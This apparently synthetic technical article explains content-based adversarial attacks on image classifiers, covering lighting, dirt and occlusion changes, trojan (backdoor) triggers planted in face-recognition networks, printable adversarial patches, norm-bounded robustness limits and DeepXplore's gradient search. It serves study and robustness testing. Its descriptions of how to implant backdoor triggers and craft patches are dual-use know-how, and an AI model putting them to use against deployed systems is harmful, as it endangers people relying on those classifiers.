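# Attacks That Change the Visible Content of Images: Trigger Patterns, Lighting, Dirt and Occlusion

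## What content-based attacks are

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "stop sign" or "the digit 7". A content-based attack causes a classifier to make mistakes by visibly changing the picture to imitate something in the world, such as dimmer light, an object in front of the lens, specks of dirt or a watermark. Most early research on fooling classifiers looked for changes too small for people to notice, but the two lines of research share nearly all their methods.

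### Images, networks and gradients

A computer stores an image as an array of numbers. A greyscale picture from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 pixels, so it has 784 numbers, each between 0 (black) and 255 (white). A colour picture has three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue. A colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels, a common size in face recognition, therefore has 150,528 numbers.

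The classifiers discussed here are deep neural networks, which are made up of layers of small computing units called neurons. A neuron multiplies the numbers it receives from the previous layer by a set of weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum. One common choice, ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero and leaves the others unchanged. The last layer produces one number per class, and a function called softmax turns these numbers into scores between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. The network outputs the class with the highest score. A training algorithm sets the weights by running many labelled pictures through the network, measuring the error with a loss function and adjusting the weights to reduce it.

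During training, the algorithm calculates how the loss responds to a small change in each weight. The same calculus can treat the weights as fixed and the pixels as variables, which gives the gradient of a class score with respect to the image. This gradient is an array of the same shape as the image, and each entry is the rate at which the score rises as that pixel gets brighter. Anyone who has the weights can compute it. An attacker moves the pixels slightly against the gradient of the correct class's score, recomputes the gradient, and repeats until the model's prediction changes.

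A content-based attack produces an adversarial example. *NIC*, a 2019 paper by Ma, Liu and colleagues on detecting such images while a network runs, gives the usual definition. If the network correctly assigns the label C(x) to an image x, an altered image x' is adversarial when it is a valid input, C(x') ≠ C(x), and Δ(x, x') ≤ ε, where Δ measures the distance between two images and ε is a limit. An attack is targeted if the attacker wants one particular wrong label, and untargeted if any wrong label will do.

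Three distances are commonly used to measure how much an image has changed. The L0 distance is the number of changed values, the L2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences (the Euclidean length of the change), and the L-infinity distance is the largest change to any one value. Suppose the 784 values of an MNIST picture run from 0 to 1. Adding 0.1 to every pixel, if none goes above 1, gives an L0 distance of 784, an L2 distance of 2.8 and an L-infinity distance of 0.1. Turning a white block of 5 × 5 pixels black gives distances of 25, 5 and 1. If the L-infinity distance is limited to 0.3, only the brighter picture is allowed. If the L0 distance is limited to 50 instead, only the picture with the black block is allowed.

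### Eleven attacks in two groups

Ma and colleagues sort eleven known attacks into two groups, which they call gradient-based and content-based. In a gradient-based attack, the attacker uses optimisation to find an image that the network gets wrong and that is as close as possible to the original, or at least within ε of it. In a content-based attack, the attacker adds something consistent with what real pictures contain and doesn't need to calculate a distance. People can still recognise many of the resulting images, even though their measured distance from the originals is large.

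| Attack | Group | Goal | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM (fast gradient sign method) | Gradient-based, L-infinity | Untargeted | Moves every pixel once by the same small amount, up or down as the gradient directs |
| BIM (basic iterative method) | Gradient-based, L-infinity | Untargeted | Takes many such steps and clips the result to stay within ε |
| Carlini–Wagner, L-infinity version | Gradient-based, L-infinity | Targeted | Optimises for the wrong label while keeping the largest change small |
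| DeepFool | Gradient-based, L2 | Untargeted | Treats the network as roughly linear and heads for a nearby class boundary |
| Carlini–Wagner, L2 version | Gradient-based, L2 | Targeted | As above, keeping the Euclidean length small |
| JSMA (Jacobian-based saliency map attack) | Gradient-based, L0 | Targeted | Changes the most influential pixel, then the next, until the label flips |
| Carlini–Wagner, L0 version | Gradient-based, L0 | Targeted | As above, keeping the number of changed pixels small |
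| Trojan | Content-based | Targeted | Stamps a pattern on the image, which imitates a watermark or stamp |
| Dirt | Content-based | Untargeted | Adds several tiny black rectangles, which imitate dirt on the lens |
| Lighting | Content-based | Untargeted | Makes all pixels darker or brighter by the same amount, which imitates different light |
| Rectangle Patching | Content-based | Untargeted | Fills one small rectangle with content that can differ from image to image, which imitates a blocked lens |

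In the slides for their conference talk, Ma and colleagues called the content-based attacks "semantic based" perturbations, which change one or a few regions of the image, and the others "pervasive" perturbations, which work at the level of pixels. These definitions don't fit their own list, because a lighting change is in the first group but changes every pixel, while JSMA is in the second but changes very few. The four content-based attacks do have one thing in common, which is that they all imitate something that happens to real photographs.

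### Why the names mislead

Content-based attacks also use gradients, although calling the other group "gradient-based" suggests that they don't. The lighting, dirt and rectangle attacks come from *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017), which presents a tool for finding errors in neural networks. The tool starts from an ordinary picture and follows gradients to change it until networks built for the same task disagree about it. It restricts each step so that the changes look like different lighting or a dirty or blocked lens. For lighting, it averages the gradient over the whole image to choose between brighter and darker, then shifts all pixels equally. For a blocked lens, it uses only the gradient inside one rectangle. For dirt, it uses a number of tiny squares and allows only darkening.

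The Trojan attack also uses gradients. In *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018) computed the colours of their pattern by gradient descent, setting the gradient to zero outside a chosen shape, such as the Apple logo.

The difference lies in which changes an attack permits. A single step of either FGSM or the lighting attack changes every pixel by the same fixed amount, but FGSM can brighten or darken each pixel independently, while the lighting attack must brighten or darken the whole image. For an MNIST image, which has 784 pixels, this gives FGSM 2^784 possible combinations and the lighting attack two.

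The permitted set is every altered version of an image that an attacker is assumed to be able to produce. Most of the attacks that Ma and colleagues call gradient-based are more precisely called norm-bounded, because their permitted set contains every image within a fixed distance of the original. DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attacks also restrict distance, but they minimize it instead of fixing a limit beforehand. In a content-based attack, the permitted set depends on what the attack imitates, such as dirt or lighting, and not on distance from the original.

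How to search the set of possible changes depends on its size. With whole-number pixel values, there are at most 510 different lighting changes, from 255 steps darker to 255 steps brighter, so a tester can try them all. A 5 × 5 rectangle on an MNIST picture can sit in 576 places, and each place allows about 10⁶⁰ different fillings. That is too many to try, so an attacker who controls the contents of the rectangle will want to use the gradient.

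### Two kinds of attacker

Attacks that change the lighting or add dirt or rectangles alter only the image, so they work on an unmodified network. Natural changes such as dusk can cause the same kind of error without an attacker. Pei and colleagues show a road scene in which a self-driving network correctly turns left, and a slightly darker version in which it turns right and hits the guardrail.

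The Trojan attack requires someone who has also altered the network. According to *Neural Cleanse*, a paper by Wang, Yao and colleagues on finding such tampering, this could be a rogue employee at the company that trains the network, a training contractor, or someone who modifies a published network and posts it online as an improved version. The trojaned network (many papers say "backdoored") behaves normally unless the image contains a particular pattern, the trigger, in which case the network gives the label the attacker chose.

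Liu and colleagues demonstrated this on VGG-Face, a public face-recognition network. They assumed full access to the network but none to its training pictures. After they retrained part of it, the network still recognised the actors A.J. Buckley and Abigail Breslin in unmarked photographs. When they added a small stamp to the photographs, it identified Breslin as Buckley. It also identified Jennifer Lopez and Ridley Scott, who were not among the people it had learned to recognise, as Buckley when the stamp was present.

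A trojaned network's clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images it classifies correctly, and its attack success rate is the share of altered images that produce the attacker's intended error. Wang and colleagues trained a digit classifier to respond to a white square of 4 × 4 pixels in the bottom right corner. The attack success rate was 99.90 per cent. Clean accuracy was 98.54 per cent, against 98.88 per cent for an untampered network of the same design, so a buyer who tests such a network on ordinary digits has almost no chance of noticing the trojan.

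### The stamp as a formula

Wang and colleagues also give a general formula for putting a trigger on an image. With x for the original, d for the pattern and m for the mask, the stamped image is

x' = (1 − m) x + m d

and the calculation runs pixel by pixel. The pattern d is an array of colours as large as the image. The mask m holds one number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, the same for all three colour channels, and fixes how far the pattern replaces what was there. Where m is 0 the original pixel stays as it was, and where m is 1 the pattern covers it completely.

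A value of m between 0 and 1 mixes the original pixel with the pattern. If the original pixel has the value 200, the pattern has 40 and m is 0.3, the result is 0.7 × 200 + 0.3 × 40 = 152. The pixel gets darker, but the picture still shows through, as it does under the pale logo of a photo agency. Liu and colleagues report a trigger for their face-recognition attack that covers 7 per cent of the image at 70 per cent transparency. If transparency has its usual meaning, m is 0.3 within the stamp and 0 outside it. Wang and colleagues write that earlier attacks used only the mask values 0 and 1, which seems to conflict with that semi-transparent stamp. Reproducing a published trigger therefore requires knowing its transparency as well as its shape and size, because the same pattern gives the network quite different input at m = 0.3 and at m = 1.

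An opaque rectangle over part of the lens also fits the formula, with m = 1 inside the rectangle and a d that the attacker may change for each picture. A lighting change does not fit the formula with any single fixed pattern. Adding the same amount to every pixel preserves the differences between pixels, whereas mixing in a pattern at a constant m shrinks them.

### The adversarial patch

One well-known attack falls between the two kinds of attacker. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, did not try to hide the change and made a printable sticker that works on networks no one has tampered with. VGG16, a standard object classifier, labelled a photograph of a table with a banana on it "banana" with 97 per cent confidence. When the sticker was on the table too, VGG16 chose "toaster" with 99 per cent confidence.

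To make the patch, Brown and colleagues pasted it into many training images at random positions, sizes and rotations, and used gradient descent to adjust its colours to maximise the target class's average score. Averaging over images keeps the patch from depending on a particular scene, so an attacker can make it once and distribute it for others to print. Brown and colleagues tested each patch size on 400 images, and their patches were far more effective than a picture of a real toaster of the same size. They argue that a classifier that must give one label to a picture of several things learns to look for the most salient item, and that the patch is more salient to the network than any real object. A version disguised as a tie-dye peace sign kept much of its effectiveness.

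The patch worked on a phone application whose network Brown and colleagues had not used to make it, but only when the patch filled a large part of the picture. They advise keeping the printed sticker within 20 degrees of upright.

Ma and colleagues count this patch and the Trojan trigger as one type of attack because whoever runs their detector cannot tell the two apart. The detector examines incoming images, and its operator does not know whether somebody has tampered with the network or what the trigger looks like. In both cases, a local pattern in the image changes the label to the attacker's choice.

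Grouping trojans with adversarial patches is wrong for someone who inspects a network before installing it. A trojaned network has altered weights that an inspector might find and repair, while a patch exploits a network that nobody has modified. Wang and colleagues correctly note that a trojan requires a modified network, but they also describe an ordinary adversarial attack as a change made for one image and useless on others. The patch of Brown and colleagues is a counterexample, because it works on many images.

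### A later meaning of the term

"Content-based" has since acquired a second meaning. *Content-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attack* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses it for edits made with Stable Diffusion, a program that generates pictures from text. The method converts a photograph into the generator's internal code, changes the code slightly to raise the classifier's loss, and converts it back into a picture. The shape, texture and colour may all change. "Unrestricted" means that the method sets no limit on pixel distance, but it still follows gradients, caps the L-infinity size of the change to the code, and includes a term that discourages a large L2 distance from the original picture.

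Unrestricted attacks are a separate line of work. *SCA* (2024) divides them into those that alter shape, texture or colour and those that edit a generator's internal representation of an image. *ScoreAdv* (2025) and *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (2025) continued the work on attacks built on diffusion models, such as Stable Diffusion. These attacks aim to produce a picture that looks natural, whatever has changed in it. A tester can name and reproduce dirt, shade or a blocked lens with a camera, but a generator's edit need not correspond to any such cause. A network that withstands one kind of "content-based" attack may not have been tested against the other.

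## Defining the permitted changes, and why distance limits miss them

Nobody can check a claim that a network withstands dirt or dim light until the claim states how much dirt and how dim. A tester writes this down as the permitted set. For a content-based attack, the simplest form is a function T that takes the original image x and some parameters p and returns the altered image. The tester also states a range P from which the attacker may choose the parameters:

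S(x) = { T(x, p) : p in P, and people give T(x, p) the same label as x }

The network withstands the attack on x if and only if it labels every image in S(x) correctly. The four changes in this family have the following parameters.

| Change | Parameters p | What the tester has to state |
|---|---|---|
| Lighting | One number b, added to every value | The largest b in each direction |
| Rectangle occlusion | Row and column of one corner, height, width, and the contents | The largest size, and whether the attacker chooses the contents or they are plain black |
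| Dirt | Row and column of each speck, and how much it darkens | The number of specks, their size and their darkness |
| Trigger | The mask's shape and opacity, and the pattern | The trigger itself, if known, and how far it may move or vary |

For lighting, T(x, b) is x + b, clipped to the range 0 to 1. A tester can try every value of b, but not every arrangement of dirt. Ten equally dark specks of 5 × 5 pixels can lie on a 224 × 224 image in roughly 10⁴⁰ ways, so a tester has to search for bad arrangements or prove that none exist.

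### The label has to survive

Without the condition about labels, the attacker always wins. Adding 1 to every pixel value turns any picture white, and a rectangle as large as the picture replaces it. Even a small rectangle can change the right answer. If it covers the top bar of a handwritten 7, a 1 remains, and a network that answers "1" is correct.

The range P can't by itself guarantee that an image keeps its label, because the same parameters affect images differently. On a 0-to-1 scale, adding 0.3 to every pixel value turns everything above 0.7 white, which leaves a dark street scene recognizable but may not leave a ski slope so. The tester has to either choose a range narrow enough for the most easily spoiled image in the test set or check images individually. Confirming that a label still applies requires asking people what they see.

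*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025), a framework for studying altered images with human judges, counts an altered image as preserving the label if people most often give it the same label as the original. The attack succeeds if the network's answer differs from that label. The framework starts only from images that have exactly one correct label and that the network already classifies correctly. Otherwise an attacker could claim success by returning an unchanged image that the network had already misclassified, or by getting the network to switch its answer from "table" to "banana" in a picture that shows both.

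Their definition also requires that the change be hard to notice. People rate how modified an image looks, and the average rating may differ from that of the originals by no more than a tolerance, which they set at 0.2. This condition is unnecessary for dirt and occlusion, because mud on a car's camera causes the same error whether or not a passer-by can see it.

### How far these changes lie from the original

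Ordinary changes in a scene are very large by the usual distance measures. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, here scaled from 0 to 1. Adding 40/255 to each value, with none reaching 1, gives an L-infinity distance of 0.157 and an L2 distance of 0.157 times the square root of 150,528, or about 61.

A black square of 50 × 50 pixels on a mid-grey image changes 5 per cent of the pixels, and each of the square's 7,500 values changes by 0.5. The L-infinity distance is therefore 0.5, and the L2 distance is 0.5 × √7,500, or about 43.

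For comparison, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, list the standard limits for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs: 4/255 for L-infinity, 3.0 for L2 and 40 for L1, which is the sum of all the absolute changes. The table gives each distance and, in brackets, that distance as a multiple of the limit. The third row is a mild case of dirt, with ten specks of 5 × 5 pixels that each darken the image by 0.3.

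| Change | L-infinity | L2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value 40/255 brighter | 0.157 (10) | 61 (20) | 23,600 (590) |
| Black 50 × 50 square on mid-grey | 0.5 (32) | 43 (14) | 3,750 (94) |
| Ten specks of dirt | 0.3 (19) | 8.2 (2.7) | 225 (5.6) |
| Standard limit | 0.0157 | 3.0 | 40 |

All three changes exceed all three limits. The limits allow only tiny lighting changes. An L2 limit of 3.0 lets the whole image brighten by about 2 of the 255 steps, and an L1 limit of 40 allows less than one step.

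Limits for small pictures are no looser. For CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 colour pictures in ten classes, the standard limits are 8/255 in L-infinity, 0.5 in L2 and 12 in L1. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) describes 8/255 in L-infinity as the most common setting for these pictures. The same brightening by 40/255 has an L2 distance of 8.7 at this size, 17 times the limit.

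Raising the limits until they allow the black square doesn't help. No value in an image is more than 0.5 from mid-grey, so an L-infinity limit of 0.5 lets an attacker replace any picture with a blank grey one. If a photograph's values have a standard deviation of 0.157, its L2 distance from a blank image of the same average brightness is 61, the same as for the brightening. An L2 limit that allows the brightening would therefore also let an attacker erase that photograph.

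A small movement can also produce a large distance. If a vertical edge between black and white runs the full height of the image and shifts by one pixel, 672 values change by 1 and the L2 distance is 26, more than eight times the limit. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) also describes the converse, in which removing a few important edges can alter what people see while the L2 distance stays small.

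*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) concludes that norm-bounded changes cannot model realistic variation. Every altered image lies at some distance from its original, so a large enough distance limit would include it, but that limit would also allow unrealistic changes.

### One classifier, both kinds of failure

A network can resist lighting changes but fail against small noise, or the reverse. A simple classifier shows why. Suppose it multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and labels the image "stop sign" if the total is above zero. For one image, this total, called the margin, is 4. The weights sum to −20 and their absolute values sum to 200, so the positive weights add up to 90 and the negative ones to −110.

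Brightening every pixel by t changes the total to 4 − 20t, as long as no value reaches 1. The answer flips once t passes 0.2. The effect is weak because the positive and negative weights nearly cancel. An attacker who can change each pixel separately avoids the cancellation by darkening those with positive weights by t and brightening those with negative weights by t. The total is then 4 − 200t, and the answer flips once t passes 0.02.

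On this image, the classifier resists every norm-bounded attack at the ImageNet limit of 4/255, since such an attack can lower the total by only 3.1. It fails if lighting may vary by 0.25. If lighting may vary by only 0.15, it resists every lighting change but fails against norm-bounded noise at 8/255.

An L-infinity limit of t allows any uniform lighting change of size up to t, so a model that resists all noise within that limit also resists those lighting changes. This is little use in practice, because realistic lighting changes are at least ten times larger than the noise limits.

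Rectangles give a third result for the same classifier. Suppose the image is mid-grey and the 50 × 50 square covers a typical share of the weights, 5 per cent of both the sum and the absolute sum. A black square raises the total slightly, to 4.5, and the answer stays correct. If the attacker instead chooses black or white for each value in the square, the total falls by 5 and the answer flips, so a test that used only black squares would miss this failure.

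Deep networks aren't linear, but for small changes the gradient acts as the weights do in a linear model. Where the gradient has both positive and negative entries, their contributions partly cancel, so uniform brightening loses much of its effect.

### Why a trigger needs separate treatment

Distance limits exclude dirt and occlusion because these changes are large, but a trigger can be small enough to stay within the limits. A one-pixel trigger on a greyscale image changes one value by at most 1, so its L2 distance is at most 1. On a colour image the maximum is 1.73, which is within the ImageNet limit of 3.0. A one-pixel trigger may exceed the L-infinity limit, but a faint pattern can stay within it. If the mask has the value 0.015 everywhere, no pixel changes by more than 0.015, which is just under 4/255.

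The usual threat model does not cover an attacker who also sets the network's weights. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection* (2026), which studies networks that compare two aerial or satellite images of one place, explicitly assumes that the model's parameters stay fixed while the attacker looks for a change that fools it. A trojan attacker picks the change first and then trains the network to respond to it, so a trigger can be weak, strange or tiny and still work. *Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free* (2026), which studies networks that control robots from images and instructions, uses L-infinity attacks as the field's standard but excludes triggers, which it says require a separate safety analysis.

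An ordinary attack needs only one p in the permitted set that causes an error, whereas a trojan's trigger has to work on practically every image the attacker will use it on. *Detecting Trojaned DNNs Using Counterfactual Attributions* (Sikka, Sur and colleagues, 2020) therefore defines a trigger as a relation between clean and stamped images. One clean image can have many valid stamped versions, since a polygon may vary in shape, colour, size and position, and a colour filter may work over many settings. The network contains the trojan if every stamped version of every image from the chosen source classes receives the attacker's target label. Sikka and colleagues assume that a usable trigger must tolerate small variations, because a camera never reproduces a pattern exactly.

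A certificate that covers a whole norm limit rules out triggers within that limit for the images it covers. This holds no matter who produced the weights, because the proof concerns the finished network. A search for errors gives much weaker evidence, because it may miss the trigger, and finding an error would not show that the network has a trojan. Errors within the limit are common even in hardened networks that nobody has trojaned. *Auto-ART* (2026), which presents an automated testing tool, includes ten published CIFAR-10 networks hardened against L-infinity noise. Under attack at 8/255, the best classifies 70.69 per cent of images correctly and the weakest 43.21 per cent.

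### The case against norm limits

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) found no compelling example of a real system whose attackers would have to keep their changes undetectable. They criticise research that claims a security benefit, and they ask what an attacker with a given goal would do. An attacker who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over or put a bag over it. To evade a traffic camera, a driver can use simulated mud on the licence plate. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match can crop the picture heavily, because the viewers are on the attacker's side and will put up with it.

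Attackers can be classified by what they are allowed to submit. The strictest rule allows only changes that people cannot distinguish from the original. The next allows any change that preserves the content, which includes changes to lighting, dirt and occlusion. Looser rules also let the attacker choose the starting image, provided that the result looks unsuspicious or carries some required content, such as an advertisement in spam. The loosest rule allows any image. Norm limits come closest to the strictest rule but model it badly, since many changes that people barely notice put the image far from the original as measured by the norm.

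Gilmer and colleagues tested a norm-based defence under the second rule. They chose the leading defence for MNIST digits, which its designers had trained to resist L-infinity changes up to 0.3 and which other researchers had failed to break within that limit. The attack left alone every pixel brighter than 0.7 and everything within two steps of such a pixel, and changed the background freely. The digits stayed legible, and the defence was 0 per cent robust. A cruder attack drew randomly oriented lines across the image without using the model's weights, and the median number of attempts before an error was six.

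Nobody had designed the defence for such changes, and the rule for finding the background works only because MNIST digits are bright strokes on black. The experiment still matters to a buyer because it shows that a defence can score well within a norm limit and still fail completely against visible changes.

They also propose a "test set attack", in which the attacker changes nothing and submits ordinary images until the model misclassifies one. Many norm-based defences lower accuracy on ordinary images, which makes this attack easier. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, disagrees with part of this argument. He thinks the total number of errors matters less to security than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and use them against several networks. FGSM errors are a tiny fraction of all possible images, yet an attacker can produce them on demand.

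*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest with no distance limit or starting image. A network had to answer "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain", and attackers with full access to it could submit any picture. An attack won if every human judge agreed on one answer and the network confidently gave the other. To stop networks from abstaining on everything, the rules capped abstentions at a fifth of a private set of ordinary pictures. The first defence to survive 90 days would win half the prize money.

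This design permits any change that meets the label condition, including dirt, shade, occlusion and changes nobody has thought of. But people have to judge every submitted image, so the draft rules limited each team to ten attacks a day. A standard test tries thousands of changes per image, too many for people to judge.

### What norm limits are good for

Gilmer and colleagues explain that researchers adopted norm limits because they allow automatic scoring. If a limit is small enough that no change within it alters the right answer, every image it allows keeps the original's label, and a program can score millions of altered images without human labeling. Goodfellow and two colleagues introduced this way of testing as a toy problem whose solution was meant to carry over to harder ones. By 2018, Gilmer and colleagues judged that the solutions had not carried over.

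Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, give the main argument for using distance limits. Their public ranking had more than 120 entries by the time of their paper, and they test the networks in it with the same four attacks and fixed limits. This makes results comparable, which matters because researchers often overestimate their own defences. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 published defences that later tests showed to be weaker than reported. Croce and colleagues choose limits at which the true label should stay the same, and they call robustness to small norm-bounded changes "a necessary but not sufficient notion of robustness".

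Whether a network needs to withstand every norm-bounded change depends on the attacker. Someone who can edit the image file can make any such change, so a network that fails within the limit is unsafe against them. Someone who can only smear the lens can't set 150,528 values independently. The linear classifier above fails at 8/255 but is safe against lighting changes of up to 0.15. If nobody can tamper with a camera's files, the network therefore doesn't need a good norm-based score, and having one doesn't replace testing the changes that can happen.

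RobustBench also ranks networks on common corruptions, which imitate natural damage to images, but it averages accuracy over corruption types and severities. This average does not measure accuracy under the worst p in a permitted set. A network that classifies each image correctly under 95 per cent of dirt arrangements has an average of 95 per cent, but an attacker who can choose the arrangement may still fool it on every image.

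Some researchers have tried to keep a single limit but measure distance in a way closer to human vision. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) uses LPIPS, which compares how two images activate the inner layers of a network, with weights fitted to people's judgements of similarity. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) reports that changes too small to notice often reverse such measures' ranking of which of two images is closer to a third. Even a perfect measure of visual similarity would not suit occlusion or dirt, because a strict limit on visible difference would exclude a conspicuous change such as a black square.

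### Permitted sets in recent evaluations

Most evaluations from 2025 and 2026 still use norm limits but no longer rely on a single limit. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) tests at L-infinity limits of 1, 2, 4 and 8/255. Scionis and colleagues instead search for the smallest change to each image that fools the network under each of the L0, L1, L2 and L-infinity norms, then use these distances to plot accuracy against every possible limit.

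Their results show how much a defence's ranking depends on the chosen limit. When they varied the L2 limit on CIFAR-10, 17 of 20 defences moved at least five places. When they varied the L-infinity limit on ImageNet, all ten moved at least two places. A vendor who quotes a ranking at only one limit may have picked a limit that favours its defence.

*How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) limits the total size of the changes to B and the change to any single value to c. With B = 40 and c = 1, an attacker can turn 40 values from black to white. With c = 0.1, the attacker has to change at least 400 values to use the same total. A small cap therefore rules out a few strong specks but allows a faint haze, while an L1 limit alone allows both. Even with the cap, the limits can't ensure that specks are square, dark or close together, as dirt would be.

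*Auto-ART* tests L-infinity limits up to 0.3, L2 limits up to 2.0 and L1 limits up to 10. Brightening a CIFAR-10 picture by 40/255 falls inside the widest L-infinity limit but far outside the L2 and L1 limits. But a tester would learn little about lighting from a failure at 0.3, because that limit also allows every pixel to change separately.

*SeFaR* (2026) comes closest to the form T(x, p). It builds on a definition of robustness that requires N(x) = N(Δ(x, f)) for every input x and every feature f in a stated set, where N(x) is the network's output and Δ alters x with respect to f. Earlier work required the user to specify one feature at a time, such as the thickness of a handwritten digit. *SeFaR* starts from a structured list written by an expert in the application, and large pretrained models extend the list during testing.

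That equation requires only that the output stay the same, so a network that misclassifies a stop sign as a speed limit sign both in daylight and at dusk satisfies it. *SeFaR* therefore adds a functional requirement, a rule that if the input meets a stated condition, the output must meet another. For example, a tester could require the network to output "stop sign" whenever the picture contains one, and then check that this holds as the light changes.

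## Producing lighting, occlusion and dirt images

After writing down the permitted set, a tester has to find an image in it that the network gets wrong. DeepXplore (Pei et al.) does this without manual labels by looking for images on which networks disagree.

### The search step by step

DeepXplore needs at least two networks, access to their weights, and a stock of ordinary pictures to start from, known as seeds. For each seed it runs this loop:

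1. Confirm that all the networks put the seed in the same class, c.
2. Pick one network, j, at random. The search tries to change only this network's answer.
3. Compute the objective below and its gradient with respect to the pixels.
4. Filter the gradient so that the step imitates lighting, a blocked lens or dirt.
5. Add s times the filtered gradient to the image.
6. If network j now gives a different class from the others, save the image, record which neurons it activated and take the next seed. Otherwise go back to step 3.

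The objective has three terms:

obj(x) = Σ F_k(x, c) − λ1 · F_j(x, c) + λ2 · f_n(x)

Here F_k(x, c) is network k's score for class c, and the sum runs over every network except j. The last term, f_n(x), is the output of neuron n, which the algorithm picks at random at each step from those that no test image has activated so far. Gradient ascent keeps the other networks' scores for c high, lowers network j's score for c, and pushes neuron n towards activation.

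Suppose three networks give a handwritten 7 scores of 0.98, 0.97 and 0.99 for "7", the search has picked the first network, and λ1 is 1. Without the neuron term, the objective starts at 0.97 + 0.99 − 0.98 = 0.98. If the search changes the scores to 0.30, 0.90 and 0.92, the objective rises to 1.52. The first network has then very probably changed its answer, while the other two still answer "7".

| Setting | What it controls | Value for the image networks |
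|---|---|---|
| λ1 | How much lowering network j's score counts against keeping the other scores high | 1 |
| λ2 | How much activating new neurons counts against producing a disagreement | 0.1 |
| s | The size of each step | 10 |
| t | The output above which a neuron counts as activated | 0 |

Of these, the step size had the largest effect on speed. On ImageNet, Pei and colleagues needed an average of 9.3 seconds to find a first disagreement at s = 0.01, 1.06 seconds at s = 10 and 6.66 seconds at s = 100, where the steps are probably long enough to overshoot. When they varied λ1 between 0.5 and 3, the time stayed between 1.21 and 1.72 seconds. A value of λ2 is harder to carry over from one network to another, because a class score can't exceed 1 but the output of a ReLU neuron has no upper limit. The same λ2 may therefore have little effect on the search in one network and dominate it in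 another.

### Three filters on the gradient

A 2 × 2 pixel image shows what the three filters in step 4 do. Suppose its gradient is 2 and −1 in the top row and −3 and −2 in the bottom row, so the mean is −1, and let s be 10. The table lists what the next step adds to each pixel.

| Filter | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +20 | −10 | −30 | −20 |
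| Lighting | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Occlusion, rectangle over the bottom row | 0 | 0 | −30 | −20 |
| Dirt, one-pixel patch at top left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dirt, one-pixel patch at bottom left | 0 | 0 | −30 | 0 |
| Dirt, one patch of 2 × 2 pixels | +20 | −10 | −30 | −20 |

The lighting filter uses only the sign of the mean. The mean is negative here, so every pixel gets darker by s, including the top left one, which its own gradient would brighten. The step would be the same if the mean were −0.001.

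The occlusion filter's rectangle can be anywhere, but it must stay in the same place from step to step, or the finished picture will contain several rectangles. Its pixels change by different amounts, so it fills with a pattern instead of turning black. The rectangle's position affects how much a step raises the objective. The increase is approximately the sum, over all pixels, of the gradient times the change, which is 130 for the bottom row and 50 for the top row.

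The dirt filter picks a tiny square patch at each step, and the specks accumulate as the loop repeats. The filter cancels the step if the mean gradient in the patch is above zero and applies it otherwise. This can still brighten individual pixels, although Pei and colleagues write that it only allows pixel values to decrease. In the last row of the table, the patch's mean is −1, so the filter applies the step and brightens the top left pixel by 20. Setting every positive entry in the patch to zero would ensure that the specks only darken the image.

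Nothing in the loop limits how much the image can change. With the lighting filter, the image can keep getting brighter until the networks disagree, no matter how little of the scene is still visible. The tester therefore has to add a check that abandons a seed once the image leaves the permitted set.

### What the search found

Pei and colleagues ran the tool on three networks for each kind of data, with 2,000 random seeds per network.

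| Data | Networks | Disagreements found |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | LeNet-1, LeNet-4, LeNet-5 | 1,073; 1,968; 827 |
| ImageNet photographs | VGG-16, VGG-19, ResNet50 | 1,969; 1,976; 1,996 |
| Road scenes | Three variants of Nvidia's DAVE-2 steering network | 1,720; 1,866; 1,930 |

Each seed seems to count at most once, because the tool's counts for three detectors of malicious Android programs stop at exactly 2,000. If so, the tool succeeded on 98 to nearly 100 per cent of the ImageNet seeds and 41 to 98 per cent of the digits.

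All nine counts come from the lighting filter. Pei and colleagues show individual pictures from the occlusion and dirt filters but give no success rates for them, so the counts don't measure how often dirt or a blocked lens fools these networks. Ma and colleagues later used all three kinds of image to test their detector.

The brightness changes were also large, at least for digits. In a separate experiment on MNIST, the average L1 distance between the altered images and their seeds was 171 to 283. Under the lighting filter, this distance is the brightness shift times 784, ignoring clipping. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the average shift was between 0.22 and 0.36. People can still read a digit after such a change, but a network that fails on these images may still work correctly in the range of lighting where its camera will be used.

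Pei and colleagues also added 100 of the images to the 60,000 training digits and trained three LeNet networks for five more epochs (passes through the data). Average accuracy improved by 1 to 3 percentage points more than when they added 100 random or norm-bounded adversarial images. This accuracy was probably not measured on ordinary digits alone, because the networks already classified 98.3 to 99.0 per cent of the test digits correctly, which left less than two points to gain. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021) object in *RobOT*, a paper on choosing test images for retraining, that studies of this kind measure accuracy on a validation set and not resistance to attack. Researchers have developed separate methods for the question of whether training on blocked images makes a network withstand occlusion.

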